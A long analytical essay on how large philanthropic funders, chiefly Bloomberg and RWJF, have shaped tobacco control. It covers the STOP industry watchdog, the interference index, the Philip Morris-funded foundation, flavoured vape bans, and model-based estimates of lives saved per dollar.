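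A country needs only one measure for its whole population to count toward the total. A country of a billion people that prints large warnings on cigarette packs adds all billion, even if cigarettes there stay cheap and people still smoke in restaurants. Thirty-three low- and middle-income countries still have none of the policies.

Tobacco taxes have lagged behind the other measures from the start. Of the 46 countries that had strengthened their policies with help from the grants by 2013, 32 had national smoke-free laws, 24 had advertising bans and 21 had picture warnings, but only 12 had raised tobacco taxes. *Low-income countries are missing out on tobacco tax gains amid aid cuts* (Ravelo, 2025) reports that, in the WHO's 2025 figures, only 40 countries, rich ones included, taxed cigarettes at 75 percent of the price or more. Yet raising prices through taxes has some of the best evidence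 behind it, and it is the only one of the six measures that brings in money.

The size of the price increase required helps to explain the delay. Suppose a pack costs $2, with $1 going to tax and $1 to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer's share stays the same, the government has to triple the tax to $3 to bring it to 75 percent of the price, and the pack then costs $4. Few finance ministers want to double the price of something that a quarter of voters buy. The gains can also be temporary. Domingo told the Philippine inquiry that smoking had fallen when taxes went up, then risen again in 2018 and 2019 when cigarettes became cheaper. The smoking rate stood at 23 percent, against a target of below 15 percent by 2020.

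Governments are still passing other kinds of tobacco control laws. In November 2026 Viet Nam, one of the ten priority countries, adopted stronger rules on tobacco and nicotine products. There has been more encouragement than action on tobacco taxes. The treaty's secretariat reports that a network of current and former legislators, meeting in Manila in August 2026, called for fuller use of these taxes to improve health and raise revenue (WHO FCTC 2026).

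## Who pays to watch the tobacco industry, and what has the watching produced?

Since 2018 Bloomberg has also paid for a watchdog that investigates the tobacco industry. Its staff collect company documents and public records, identify who funds the groups that argue the industry's case, and score governments on how well they keep cigarette companies out of health policy. They share their findings with campaigners and reporters.

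### The documents archive

This kind of research grew out of work that relied largely on the industry's own documents, such as Slade's on nicotine and White and Bero's on the campaign against ASSIST. The American Legacy Foundation paid the University of California, San Francisco, to catalogue millions of pages of these documents and put them online where anyone could search them. The library opened in 2002. Legacy's money came from the cigarette companies' settlement, so the companies indirectly paid for the archive.

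The library still takes in new material. Gray-Lkhagvadorj cites a 2018 presentation in which the e-cigarette maker Juul picked out members of Congress to lobby. Such documents usually reach the library only after a lawsuit, often years late, so campaigners need other sources to learn what a company is doing now.

### STOP and its partners

Academics and journalists in the Tobacco Control Research Group at the University of Bath, in England, have published their findings about the tobacco industry on a website called TobaccoTactics since 2011, according to Medical Xpress (2018). A British research council was among the early funders. By 2018 the site had more than 750 profiles of people and organisations linked to the industry.

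In March 2018 Bloomberg Philanthropies opened a competition to run a global watchdog and offered $20 million over three years. Bath won it together with the Union and the Global Center for Good Governance in Tobacco Control (GGTC), based in Thailand. They called the watchdog STOP (Stopping Tobacco Organizations and Products). WHO's *Bloomberg Philanthropies selects Global Centre for Good Governance in Tobacco Control* puts the grant to the three partners at $15 million. The other $5 million may have been for grants from STOP to groups in developing countries. The full budget was almost $7 million a year, about a tenth of what Bloomberg was then committing to tobacco control abroad.

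The University of Bath does much of the investigating and runs the TobaccoTactics website, and the Thai centre compiles an index of industry interference. The Union brought in Vital Strategies, which helped produce the Tobacco Atlas, a collection of national smoking statistics, and now employs STOP's director. Bloomberg also wanted a rapid response team to write briefings and opinion pieces for local campaigners.

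Researchers who monitor the tobacco industry now use freedom of information requests, as the industry did before them. For the latest British edition of the index, they drew on lobbying records, parliamentary papers and replies to hundreds of these requests, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Launch of UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025*. In 2011 Philip Morris used freedom of information law to seek the raw data from Stirling University's research on young people's smoking, and dealing with this took up a great deal of the university's time. Such requests burden officials whoever sends them, but a minister's meetings with a cigarette company are a more suitable subject for them than teenagers' survey answers.

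STOP also publishes a list of groups it considers allies of the industry, including Forest, a British smokers' lobby that tobacco companies fund. Forest's director complained in *Forest Unfiltered*, on his blog Taking Liberties, that Bloomberg was spending $20 million on a database that mostly sent readers to TobaccoTactics. He described the list fairly, but the $20 million also paid for the index, the atlas and the grants.

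### Scoring governments

Article 5.3 of the WHO treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. In 2014 a Southeast Asian alliance of campaign groups, GGTC's parent organisation, wrote a questionnaire to measure how well governments do this. Campaigners in each country use public information to answer 20 questions and score each answer from 0 to 5, with higher scores meaning more interference. *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) reports that the first global edition covered 33 countries in 2019 and the fifth covered 100.

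Action on Smoking and Health scored the United States at 89, up from 80 in 2023. It gave the results first to The Hill, which reported them in *Tobacco industry's policy interference on the rise*.

| Subject | Questions | US score, 2025 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry's part in making policy | 4 | 15 | 20 |
| Corporate charity | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Benefits to the industry | 2 | 10 | 10 |
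| Unnecessary contact with officials | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Transparency | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Conflicts of interest | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Preventive measures | 5 | 22 | 25 |
| Total | 20 | 89 | 100 |

Some of the evidence behind these scores is strong. The number of tobacco lobbyists and lobbying firms registered in the states rose from 927 in 2023 to 1,273 in 2025. A company linked to R.J. Reynolds and its affiliates gave $10 million to a political committee supporting Donald Trump's 2024 campaign, and his administration dropped the proposed menthol ban within days of taking office.

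The size of the rise is less certain. The United States never ratified the treaty, so the question about delegations to treaty meetings does not apply to it. In 2025 the index's compilers therefore divided the country's 89 points by 95 instead of 100, which gives the 94 listed in Global Tobacco Index's *Global Rankings 2025* (2025). If they made the same adjustment in 2023, the earlier 80 stood for 76 points, and the like-for-like rise was 13 points, not nine. They may well have, because Global Tobacco Index's *Global Rankings 2023* (2023) gives the Dominican Republic, which is also outside the treaty, a score of 100, and a country that skips a question can't reach 100 without the adjustment. The questionnaire also changed between the two editions, according to BMJ's *2025 Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index* (2025), so some of the rise may come from the new wording.

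Gray-Lkhagvadorj partly attributes the higher score to the closure of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health. But the layoffs came on April 1, 2025, just after the period the index covers. She lists the closure under a question about whether the government agrees to industry requests to delay tobacco laws. Tobacco companies surely benefited from the closure, but she cites no evidence that they had asked for the layoffs.

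Comparisons between countries are weaker still. A score of 0 can mean that campaigners found no evidence, which favours governments that keep their dealings secret. Gray-Lkhagvadorj acknowledges that American lobbying is unusually open and that this gave her more to report. The questions on transparency only partly correct for this. Iran scored 36 and Germany 70, and it is hard to know how much of that gap comes from differences in what the public can find out. *The UK Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2023* counts opposition parties and backbench members of parliament as part of the government, and a team using a narrower definition would probably find less interference.

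### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

STOP's work on the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World shows how the group traces money. The foundation began in September 2017 with a pledge of $80 million a year for 12 years from Philip Morris International (PMI), which sells Marlboro outside the United States. The foundation said it was "free from the control or influence of any third party", and critics could compare that description with its public tax returns.

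The foundation filed its return for 2018, its first full year, in May 2019, and Bath's researchers analysed it in STOP's *Latest Tax Return Sheds Light on The Philip Morris-funded Foundation*. PMI was still the only donor. The foundation had spent $6.46 million on grants and contributions and $7.6 million on communications, including $5.2 million for Ogilvy, a public relations firm that had worked for the cigarette maker since the 1950s. It had also paid $2.11 million to a law firm that had represented PMI in 2015. The foundation had left another $47.5 million unspent, which the researchers took as a sign that it was struggling to find anyone who would accept its grants.

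The payments to PMI's former advisers are good reason to doubt that the foundation was as independent as it said. The unspent money is much weaker evidence, because new foundations often spend slowly and this one had already approved $19.2 million in future grants. In 2019 it paid out $70.4 million for purposes it classed as charitable, according to ProPublica's *Global Action To End Smoking Inc*. That total includes more than grants, but it suggests the foundation had little trouble spending money by then.

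PMI's contributions to the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World fell to $45 million in 2020, $40 million in 2021 and $17.5 million in 2022. In September 2023 PMI and the foundation agreed on a final grant and ended the pledge, and the foundation's tax return for that year shows $140 million in contributions. From 2018 to 2023 the foundation received $402.5 million, about 42 percent of the $960 million promised. It said it would take no more tobacco money, and in May 2024 it changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking. It invested most of PMI's remaining money in corporate bonds and US Treasury securities, according to Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World Grantees*.

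The next table combines ProPublica's figures for contributions with those in STOP's *GAES Tax Return Sheds Light on Where it’s Shrinking* (2026).

| Year | Contributions received | Grants | Paid to grantees | Approved for later payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $17.5 million | 60 | $27.7 million | $29.5 million |
| 2023 | $140 million | 53 | $21.7 million | $5.0 million |
| 2024 | $35,317 | 47 | $19.5 million | $9.5 million |
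| 2025 | $5,821 | 38 | $13.1 million | $1.4 million |

STOP suggests that the decline may mean more researchers are refusing the money. A simpler explanation is that the funder has almost no new income and is making its savings last. It had $129 million at the end of 2024, after spending $29.3 million that year. At that rate the money would run out in 2029, or slightly later with investment income. The number of applicants each year would help distinguish between the two explanations, but tax returns don't include it.

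Global Action to End Smoking still calls itself independent, and the claim is more plausible than it was before 2023 because PMI can no longer threaten to stop funding it. Its stated mission is to end the use of cigarettes and other tobacco products that people burn. It promotes harm reduction, which includes encouraging smokers to switch to less dangerous nicotine products.

Its choice of grantees has changed less. The largest recipient in 2025 was Knowledge-Action-Change, a British group that received $2.6 million, a fifth of that year's payments, and has collected more than $13.5 million since 2017. In an earlier report that the foundation funded, the group opposed heavy regulation and high taxes on what it calls safer nicotine products, a position that suits PMI because it sells them. People can hold that view without being paid to. The tax returns show that PMI's money still supports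 groups whose arguments help its business, but not that PMI chose the grantees.

### What changed as a result?

The foundation did struggle to win acceptance, but STOP was only partly responsible. The WHO issued a statement against the foundation in September 2017, the month it was launched and before STOP existed. Hundreds of public health organisations also refused to work with it, and GGTC published an open letter to the WHO about it in January 2019. But Cornell University trains researchers in poorer countries with the organisation's money, and in September 2026 the organisation announced a grant to the University of Chicago to help would-be kidney donors quit smoking.

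In the clearest case of returned money, Medscape, a website for doctors, gave back almost $3 million to PMI in April 2024 after a backlash over PMI-sponsored courses on harm reduction, according to STOP's *FSFW 2023 Tax Return*. STOP's research may have helped the critics, but STOP does not say there who started the backlash. Journal policies are even harder to credit to STOP. *The BMJ*, for example, stopped considering research funded by the tobacco industry in 2013.

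Some countries have also changed their laws. Peru recently became the ninth to write Article 5.3 into its tobacco legislation, and Assunta counts 18 countries that made some kind of progress, but she does not trace these changes to the index. Of the 90 countries in both of the last two editions, 46 had worse scores in 2025 and 34 had better ones. The worse scores do not prove that the index failed, since campaigners who get better at finding interference will also report more of it.

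A change of government can affect policy more than the index does. New Zealand fell from second in 2023 to 53rd in 2025, after a new government repealed a law meant to create a smoke-free generation. The minister responsible, Casey Costello, called the index "ridiculous" and said that what mattered was smoking rates and pressure on the industry, Metro News reported. She was right that none of the 20 questions covers smoking rates. But the index is meant to measure the industry's access to government, so that omission is not a reason to dismiss New Zealand's score.

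### Can an advocate's researchers be fair?

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World once funded a ranking of tobacco companies. In Tobacco Tactics' *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s Tobacco Transformation Index*, the Bath group argued that the ranking could not be considered objective, because all of the foundation's money came from the industry. If the source of funding alone can rule out objectivity, the interference index has a similar problem. Bloomberg and Gates support the centre that produces it, and it scores governments on how well they resist the tobacco industry, which both donors oppose. STOP itself says that campaigners can use the index as "a key advocacy tool".

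Unlike PMI, which makes money when people buy its products, Bloomberg does not profit when they quit. But he does want a particular result, and his grantees depend on him to renew their funding. Some grantees are also involved in the disputes they judge. Ulysses Dorotheo, one of the index's editors, defended the Philippine FDA during the inquiry into its Bloomberg grant. The Philippines received the worst possible score in the index for the industry's role in making policy.

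Tobacco Tactics' defence is that readers can check its sources. Its *General Disclaimer* states that funders have no input into the research and that the site has a strict policy on references, but it does not promise that every page is accurate. This defence is good when the underlying record is strong, as in Assunta's account of 38 Slovenian members of parliament who tried to delay plain cigarette packaging by three years. Slovenia's anti-corruption commission had released documents showing that the members copied text written by industry lobbyists, so readers do not have to take the word of Bloomberg's grantees for it.

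Checking also turns up mistakes. Assunta writes that a Brazilian senator went on a PMI-sponsored trip to Italy in May 2023 and introduced a bill to legalise e-cigarettes that October. An appendix to the same index dates the trip to May 2024, which would mean it came after the bill and could not explain it. Assunta also reports that the senator admitted the industry had helped draft the bill, which is much better evidence of its influence. The American edition's examples of conflicts of interest include a Pennsylvania appointment that a newspaper reported in 2009.

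Readers can check STOP's published claims, but they can't easily see what its researchers chose not to investigate. STOP's job is to expose the tobacco industry, so its staff have little reason to look for harmless meetings with cigarette companies or to send information requests about Bloomberg's own grantees. Lawmakers, not STOP, got the Philippine FDA to disclose its Bloomberg grant.

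## Did the large funders narrow what the movement argued for?

STOP's staff have little reason to investigate Bloomberg's other grantees. This is a small example of a wider worry about donors who supply so much of a field's money that their choices largely determine which work gets done. Projects they dislike may never happen, and people who depend on them may keep quiet about disagreements. In *Philanthro-colonialism*, the journalist Marc Gunther cites the Stanford professor Rob Reich's view that the philanthropy of the very rich is an exercise of power and therefore deserves scrutiny.

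Such influence is hard to prove because donors choose grantees who already agree with them, so a charity's support for its funder's favourite policy does not show that the money changed its position. Better evidence would be a group that changed its position after receiving a grant while similar groups that received no grant kept theirs.

### Lawsuits and ridicule

In 1996 several veterans of the campaign told Marchetti that foundations had arrived late and were funding safe projects. John Banzhaf of Action on Smoking and Health said they had mostly paid for education and policy research, and were very reluctant to fund "things which are on the cutting edge". He thought legal action achieved far more per dollar. His group had helped to get smoking banned on domestic flights, and he believed it could already have limited smoking in public places if it had had more money for lawyers.

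Alan Blum's group, Doctors Ought to Care, called Marlboro "Barfboro" and protested at sports events that tobacco companies sponsored. RWJF twice refused to fund the group. In a 1992 letter, a programme officer explained that the group's proposed broadcast advertising campaign would cost an "enormous amount of money" and "would not be a strategic use of grant funds". Eric Solberg, the group's executive director, suspected that foundations found it too radical.

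RWJF's explanation is believable, since television is expensive and the group's budget never exceeded about $150,000. The foundation did give the group's Washington State branch almost $200,000 through SmokeLess States. But that programme funded coalitions, so the grant doesn't disprove Blum's complaint that hardly anyone would pay for ridicule.

Robin Hobart of Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights asked what people should do if RWJF was "the only game in town" and said no. A researcher in Arizona had telephoned her after RWJF refused to fund a study of how smoking restrictions affect restaurants' business, and had no idea who else to ask. Nancy Kaufman, the RWJF vice-president, said that a call for proposals on tobacco usually drew several hundred applications, of which the foundation might be able to fund 20. She wanted other foundations to join in and called tobacco "a wide-open field".

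Kaufman was right that there was plenty to do, but that didn't help an applicant who had no other funder to ask. RWJF probably didn't object to the Arizona study's subject, since it later paid coalitions to campaign for clean indoor air laws. It received so many applications that it must have refused good projects whose aims it shared. When there is only one large funder, a single mistaken refusal can end a project. If there had been five, the researcher could have tried the other four.

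The lawsuits are a better test of whether RWJF's caution narrowed the movement, because their results are known. The tax on foundation lobbying does not cover litigation, so RWJF could have paid for it. By October 1996, 16 states had sued the cigarette companies, and the state lawsuits eventually produced the Master Settlement Agreement and forced the release of millions of internal documents. Banzhaf was right about the value of litigation, and foundations largely missed what was probably the most productive tactic of the decade.

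The movement lost less than he feared, however, because it had sources of support other than the large funders. Attorneys general and trial lawyers brought the cases anyway, and the American Legacy Foundation later began spending settlement payments on broadcast advertising.

To show that RWJF was biased against confrontation, and not just short of money, someone would have to compare how often it refused different types of project. If it funded one in 15 research proposals but none of the equally good proposals for lawsuits, that would be evidence of bias. Nobody seems to have made the comparison, and Banzhaf and Blum both wanted grants themselves.

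### Why children?

RWJF's trustees agreed to work on tobacco only after a compromise that put young people first, and the foundation later helped create a national group with "kids" in its name. Bridgespan describes this focus as "a politically palatable entry point" to the broader issue. The trustees had found that it avoids arguments about adults' free choice. Lynn Kozlowski, a professor of community health, thinks people especially fear harm to children because they see them as pure. There is also a scientific case for the focus. John Pierce, a public health professor who supports Bloomberg's work, says it is easier to stop people from starting than to get them to quit.

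Critics object that prevention takes decades to save many lives. Smoking kills mostly in middle and old age, so nearly all the 480,000 Americans it was killing each year had started long before. Helping smokers quit would have saved lives much sooner. Steven Schroeder, who had led RWJF when it chose to begin with young people, was among those who later complained, saying "It's discouraging that smokers have fallen off the radar" in Gunther (2021), *Bloomberg's Millions Funded an Effective Campaign Against Vaping*, an article for The Chronicle of Philanthropy. By then American smokers were disproportionately poor and less educated, with little political influence. RWJF's later strategy for neglected groups was partly a response to the same problem.

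The focus on children affected the slogans more than the policies. Cigarette taxes and smoking bans affect adults at least as much, and after 2000 SmokeLess States also sought insurance coverage for treatment to quit. Bridgespan repeats the Campaign's figures that youth smoking has fallen by 84 percent since 1996 and adult smoking by 45 percent. This gap would probably exist even if adults had received equal attention, because the youth rate falls as soon as fewer teenagers start, while the adult rate still includes people who started forty years ago.

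The theme also appealed to organisations that did not need RWJF's money. The FDA built its 1995 proposal around minors, and small foundations in Kansas and Pennsylvania were paying local groups to keep children from smoking. This suggests shared conviction, or at least a shared political calculation. RWJF went further and made the theme permanent by founding an organisation around it, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Long after the foundation's money had become a small part of its budget, a group with that name would have found it awkward to recommend a nicotine product that teenagers liked.

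### Bloomberg's campaign against flavours

That product was the electronic cigarette, which heats a liquid, usually containing nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. Vaping took off in the United States after Juul, a high-nicotine brand, appeared in 2015. Altria, the country's largest cigarette maker, paid $12.8 billion for 35 percent of the company in 2018.

In September 2019 Bloomberg Philanthropies (2019) announced a three-year, $160 million programme led by the Campaign. It aimed to ban all flavoured e-cigarettes and marketing that appeals to children, and to stop online sales until sellers could keep children from buying. In *Ban Flavored E-Cigarettes to Protect Our Children*, an article written with Matthew Myers, Bloomberg promised to help at least 20 cities and states pass such bans. The $140 million for American teenagers in the 2023 round brought the total to $300 million.

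Bloomberg also gave $9.4 million of his own money to campaigns over two San Francisco ballot measures in 2018 and 2019, which was 84 percent of what his side raised. Tobacco companies, led by Juul, spent far more and lost both times. By early 2023 Bloomberg Philanthropies was crediting its programme with 55 state and local flavour bans.

The funders' main argument was that e-cigarettes were addicting a new generation. One in five high school students vaped in 2018, up 78 percent in a year, and 97 percent of young users chose flavoured products. Bloomberg and Myers pointed out that 13-year-olds do not use cotton-candy pods to quit smoking. They also cited studies in which young people who vaped were more likely to smoke later. Myers told Gunther that the harm to children far outweighed any documented benefit to adult smokers.

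Their opponents favour harm reduction for smokers who will not or cannot quit. Nicotine is addictive, but other chemicals in smoke cause most of the disease. Kenneth Warner and David Mendez added vaping to their computer model of American smoking and found that it would save more lives than it took under all but the most pessimistic assumptions. In 2021, 15 former presidents of the Society for Research on Nicotine and Tobacco argued that the possible benefits to adult smokers "deserve attention equal to the risks to youths". These researchers fear that flavour bans and frightening messages will keep people smoking.

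Bloomberg sometimes overstated his case against vaping. "Vaping is as bad, if not worse, than smoking," he said at the launch of his campaign against youth vaping, according to WABC's *Michael Bloomberg pledges $160 million to stop kids from vaping, using e-cigarettes* (2019). He also suggested on television that vaping could lower a child's IQ by 10 or 15 points. There is no good evidence for that claim, though scientists disagree about whether nicotine harms the adolescent brain in smaller ways.

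The evidence that vaping leads to smoking is also weaker than the funders implied, because teenagers who try one forbidden thing tend to try others. Warner notes that the largest annual rise in vaping, in 2013–14, coincided with the largest percentage fall in high school seniors' smoking in more than forty years of surveys. A large gateway effect is hard to reconcile with that fall, though vaping could still lead some teenagers to smoke.

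### What happened to vaping and smoking

In the national survey, the share of high school students who vaped fell from 27.5 percent in 2019 to 14.1 percent in 2022 and 7.1 percent in early 2025. *E-Cigarette and Nicotine Pouch Use Among Youth, United States, 2025* (Jones, Cordova and Hoffmeyer, 2026) provides the latest figure, which is less exact than it looks because only 36 percent of the schools approached took part. Jones works for the CDC Foundation, a partner in Bloomberg's programme, but the survey is public and a falling trend would not help someone trying to exaggerate the problem. About 390,000 middle and high school students still vape every day, and nine in ten young users choose flavours.

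It is less clear that the bans caused the fall. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*, compared six states that had banned flavours with states that had not. In their data, which came from a different school survey, high school vaping fell between 2019 and 2023 from 24.1 to 14.0 percent in the states with bans and from 24.6 to 17.2 percent in the others. Vaping therefore fell about three-quarters as much in states without a ban. Two national changes may also have contributed to the decline: Congress had raised the minimum age for buying tobacco products to 21, and the pandemic had closed schools.

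The next table gives the estimated effect of the bans, in percentage points, relative to the trend elsewhere. It also includes *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024), which covers daily use among people aged 18 to 29. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Study | Group | Vaping | Smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | High school students, 2023 | −2.7 | +0.6 |
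| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 18–24, 2023 | −6.0 | +3.2* |
| Cheng and colleagues | Ages 25 and over, 2023 | −1.2* | +0.6 |
| Friedman and colleagues | Ages 18–29, daily use, 2016–2023 | −3.6* | +2.2* |

Smoking was falling everywhere, so the plus signs mean it fell more slowly in the states with bans. Both studies use the same telephone survey for adults, which makes their agreement less impressive. Cheng and colleagues also found more smoking than expected among high school students in 2021, but the difference had faded by 2023. Another study, *The Effect of E-Cigarette Flavor Bans on Tobacco Use*, found that the bans cut frequent and everyday vaping among young people by 1.2 to 2.5 points. But it too found signs that some young people smoked instead, most clearly at ages 18 to 20.

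Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how harmful vaping is compared with smoking. In Friedman and colleagues' more cautious estimate, the bans produced 3.1 extra daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers. They cite a survey in which experts rated vaping, on average, 37 percent as harmful as smoking. At that rate, five fewer vapers would offset only 1.85 extra smokers. Vaping would have to be about 61 percent as harmful as smoking for the bans' benefits to equal their harms among young adults. But the margins of error are wide. At the ends most favourable to the bans, there is only one extra smoker for every five fewer vapers, and the bans do more good than harm. The calculation also leaves out teenagers.

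The critics worried most about middle-aged and older smokers, who are closest to dying of smoking. Their argument has a weakness too, because Cheng and colleagues found no clear change in smoking among people aged 25 and over. The margin of error still allows for an increase of up to about two percentage points.

E-cigarettes help people quit smoking. *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking*, a Cochrane review updated in August 2026, covers 80 studies and 29,861 adults. Of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes, 8 to 10 stop smoking for at least six months, compared with 6 of every 100 who use patches, gum or similar products. The reviewers are confident in that difference, though they want longer studies of safety.

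This settles only part of the dispute, because most flavour bans leave tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes on sale, and it remains unclear whether smokers need flavours such as mango or blueberry to switch. In May 2026 the FDA authorised fruit-flavoured e-cigarettes for the first time. Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* that many smokers in the manufacturer's three-month study had switched completely, but those given fruit flavours had not done significantly better than those given tobacco flavour. In earlier applications, menthol e-cigarettes had done significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones.

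On present evidence, the critics are right that e-cigarettes help smokers and that flavour bans probably lead some young adults to smoke. Flavours do attract teenagers, as the funders argue, but flavour bans have reduced teenage vaping less than the national decline suggests. A total ban on e-cigarettes, such as San Francisco's, is much harder to defend than a flavour ban while shops can still sell cigarettes.

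### Did the grantees follow the money?

Some of the movement's charities changed their advice. The American Cancer Society used to say on its website that switching completely to e-cigarettes was preferable to continuing to smoke. By 2021 it said that people should not use them to quit. The heart and lung associations had moved in the same direction, and all three charities were receiving Bloomberg's money, either directly or through the Campaign. Laura Makaroff, a senior vice-president at the cancer society, said it had changed its position because vaping had spread and the FDA had failed to regulate it.

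Her explanation is plausible. The FDA and the surgeon general declared youth vaping an epidemic in 2018, a year before Bloomberg launched his programme. The Truth Initiative, formerly the American Legacy Foundation, also dropped its support for harm reduction, although it had an endowment from the tobacco settlement and did not need Bloomberg's money to survive. The heart association put $612,000 into the San Francisco campaigns, which suggests it cared about the result. In *Michael Bloomberg Is Providing the Leadership We Need*, Vital Strategies describes Bloomberg's concerns about e-cigarettes as ones "that we have shared", though a grantee would presumably say this whether or not it was true.

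Myers also differed somewhat from his donor. Four months after Bloomberg called vaping as bad as smoking, Myers (2020), in *New Article Definitively Refutes Claim that E-Cigarettes are 95% Safer than Cigarettes*, accepted that e-cigarettes expose users to fewer harmful chemicals but insisted that they were "definitely not safe". The correction was mild and did not mention Bloomberg.

The money probably did not cause the change of mind, but it may have made a second change harder. By 2025 teenage vaping had fallen by about three-quarters from its peak, and there was more evidence that e-cigarettes help people quit. One might expect a charity that had opposed e-cigarettes because of an epidemic among teenagers to have softened its position. The Campaign, which got nearly all its revenue from two grantors, would have risked a great deal by doing so. Comparing the dates on which each charity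 rewrote its advice with the dates of its grants would help to separate influence from conviction, though the charities' internal discussions would help more.

Many of the best-known dissenters no longer ran the organisations they disagreed with. Schroeder had left RWJF, Cheryl Healton the Truth Initiative, and Cliff Douglas the American Cancer Society. They may have felt free to speak because they no longer had to raise money. But they had also made their careers fighting cigarettes, and might have cared more about adult smokers than their successors did, regardless of who was paying. In the 1997 settlement dispute, by contrast, hundreds of groups that did not depend on the Campaign openly opposed it.

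In 2021 Schroeder, Healton, Warner, Douglas and others asked to meet Bloomberg privately about their concerns, but he declined, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Debate Over Vaping Might Derail the War on Tobacco* (2023). Gunther, who wrote that article and the one from 2021, is not neutral. He told Philanthropy Daily that he saw a significant risk of Bloomberg's campaign doing more harm than good. Even so, refusing to meet some of the movement's most experienced people is a bad sign in a donor with this much influence.

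Similar complaints come from poorer countries. Joseph Magero, who chairs an African group that promotes safer alternatives to smoking, alleged in Filter's *Will New Bloomberg Funds Spread Vape Bans in Low-Income Countries?* that Bloomberg's grants are "offered in return for policy amendments". Magero is an advocate for the opposing side, and the best-documented case counts against his allegation. The Philippine FDA took Bloomberg's money and then chose to regulate e-cigarettes, although Bloomberg's partner organization wanted a ban.

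The strongest evidence of narrowing is how little philanthropic money went to advocates of tobacco harm reduction. Ethan Nadelmann, the founder of the Drug Policy Alliance, said in 2021 that there was "essentially, no philanthropic funding to support harm reduction" in tobacco. Governments and charities outside Bloomberg's network continued to fund research on the subject. Cancer Research UK, for example, funds the Cochrane review. But advocates had no donor comparable to Bloomberg, and their largest source of money was the foundation that Philip Morris International had created. Taking that money made it easy for opponents to dismiss them, whatever the merits of their argument.

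Douglas tried to solve this problem when he became head of that foundation in October 2023, after its board agreed to take no more tobacco money. He planned to look for other donors and bring the two sides together. He left in June 2025, and by September 2026 the organisation had still not found a major new donor, according to STOP, which Bloomberg funds.

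## How many lives did the money save per dollar?

Hardly anyone in tobacco control doubts that cigarette taxes and smoking bans save lives, and even Bloomberg's critics on vaping spent their careers fighting for these measures. It is much harder to estimate how many of those lives a funder's money saved. According to Open Philanthropy, RWJF's evaluators calculated that the foundation had invested $29 for each potential year of life saved. The Bloomberg Initiative says it has saved 35.2 million lives with $1.6 billion, or about $45 per life.

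Few charities of any kind report figures this good. RWJF's figure comes from SimSmoke, a computer model that estimates the effects of tobacco policies, and Bloomberg's almost certainly comes from a simplified version of it. Each calculation attributes the full effect of the policies to a single funder, though many other people worked for them.

### An America where nothing changed after 1993

SimSmoke starts with the American population of 1993, grouped by age and by whether people smoke, used to smoke or never smoked. Each year the model adds births, removes deaths and moves some people between the smoking groups. People can start smoking until about age 25. After that, smokers can quit, and some of those who quit relapse. To count deaths from smoking, the model subtracts the death rate of people who never smoked from that of smokers the same age, then multiplies the difference by the number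 of smokers that age. It does the same for former smokers.

The model represents each policy as a percentage cut in smoking, which Chaloupka and colleagues based on published research and the advice of an expert panel. A 10 percent price rise cuts the number of smokers by 6 percent among those under 18, 3 percent at ages 18 to 24, 2 percent at 25 to 34 and 1 percent among older people. A complete ban on smoking in workplaces, restaurants and bars cuts smoking by 10 percent, and workplaces account for 7 of those 10 points. When two policies apply, the model multiplies the shares of smokers remaining after each. A 10 percent price rise leaves 97 percent of smokers aged 18 to 24, and a complete ban leaves 90 percent of those, so together they cut smoking in that group by 12.7 percent.

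The economists ran the model twice. One run included the tax increases and state smoking bans that took effect between January 1993 and June 2009. The other kept taxes and bans as they were at the start of 1993. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of the policies. Researchers could compare the first run with surveys of how many people smoked, but they can't check the second this way because its conditions never occurred.

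| Policies since 1993 | Fewer smokers in 2010 | Deaths averted by 2010 | Fewer smokers in 2063 | Deaths averted by 2063 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State smoking bans | 1,685,363 | 18,937 | 2,376,731 | 673,854 |
| State and federal taxes | 2,424,914 | 16,714 | 6,320,595 | 893,824 |
| Taxes and the settlement price rise | 3,717,956 | 37,982 | 9,122,482 | 1,420,875 |
| All three | 5,332,504 | 60,451 | 12,049,270 | 2,094,112 |

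Cigarette companies raised prices in November 1998 to cover the cost of the Master Settlement Agreement. This "settlement price rise" accounts for 35 percent of the deaths averted by 2010 and 25 percent of those averted by 2063. RWJF has a weak claim to credit for these averted deaths, since state attorneys general and trial lawyers brought the lawsuits that led to the settlement.

### Why 2.1 million is so much more than 60,000

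About 97 percent of the prevented deaths in the larger total fall after 2010. Higher prices mainly keep teenagers from starting, and a 15-year-old kept from starting in 2000 would probably not have died of smoking before the 2040s. Because smoking takes decades to kill, it would be wrong to ignore the later deaths, but they are a forecast that depends on what happens over half a century.

In their forecast, Chaloupka and colleagues made the especially generous assumption that cigarette taxes would keep pace with inflation from 2009 until 2063. At 2.5 percent inflation, a $1 tax left unchanged after 2009 would be worth about 26 cents in 2009 dollars by 2063. Preventing this would require tax increases, and the $700 million does not include the cost of campaigning for them.

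The forecast of how many people would smoke also looks too high. The model's forecast for 2063 is 48.2 million American smokers without the policies and about 36 million with them. But by 2023 only 10.8 percent of adults smoked, fewer than 30 million people. Vaping and later laws may explain some of the decline. If it would have happened without the earlier policies, those policies had fewer people left to save.

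Other errors make the estimate of lives saved too low. *IMPACT*, Chaloupka's (2011) slides on the results, says the calculation leaves out, among other things, local taxes and smoking bans, advertising campaigns and help with quitting. The calculation also omits deaths from other people's smoke. And the model may start with too few smokers. The evaluators' figures imply that roughly 50 million adults smoked in 2009, but the model has about 36 million smokers in 2010, perhaps because it uses a different survey.

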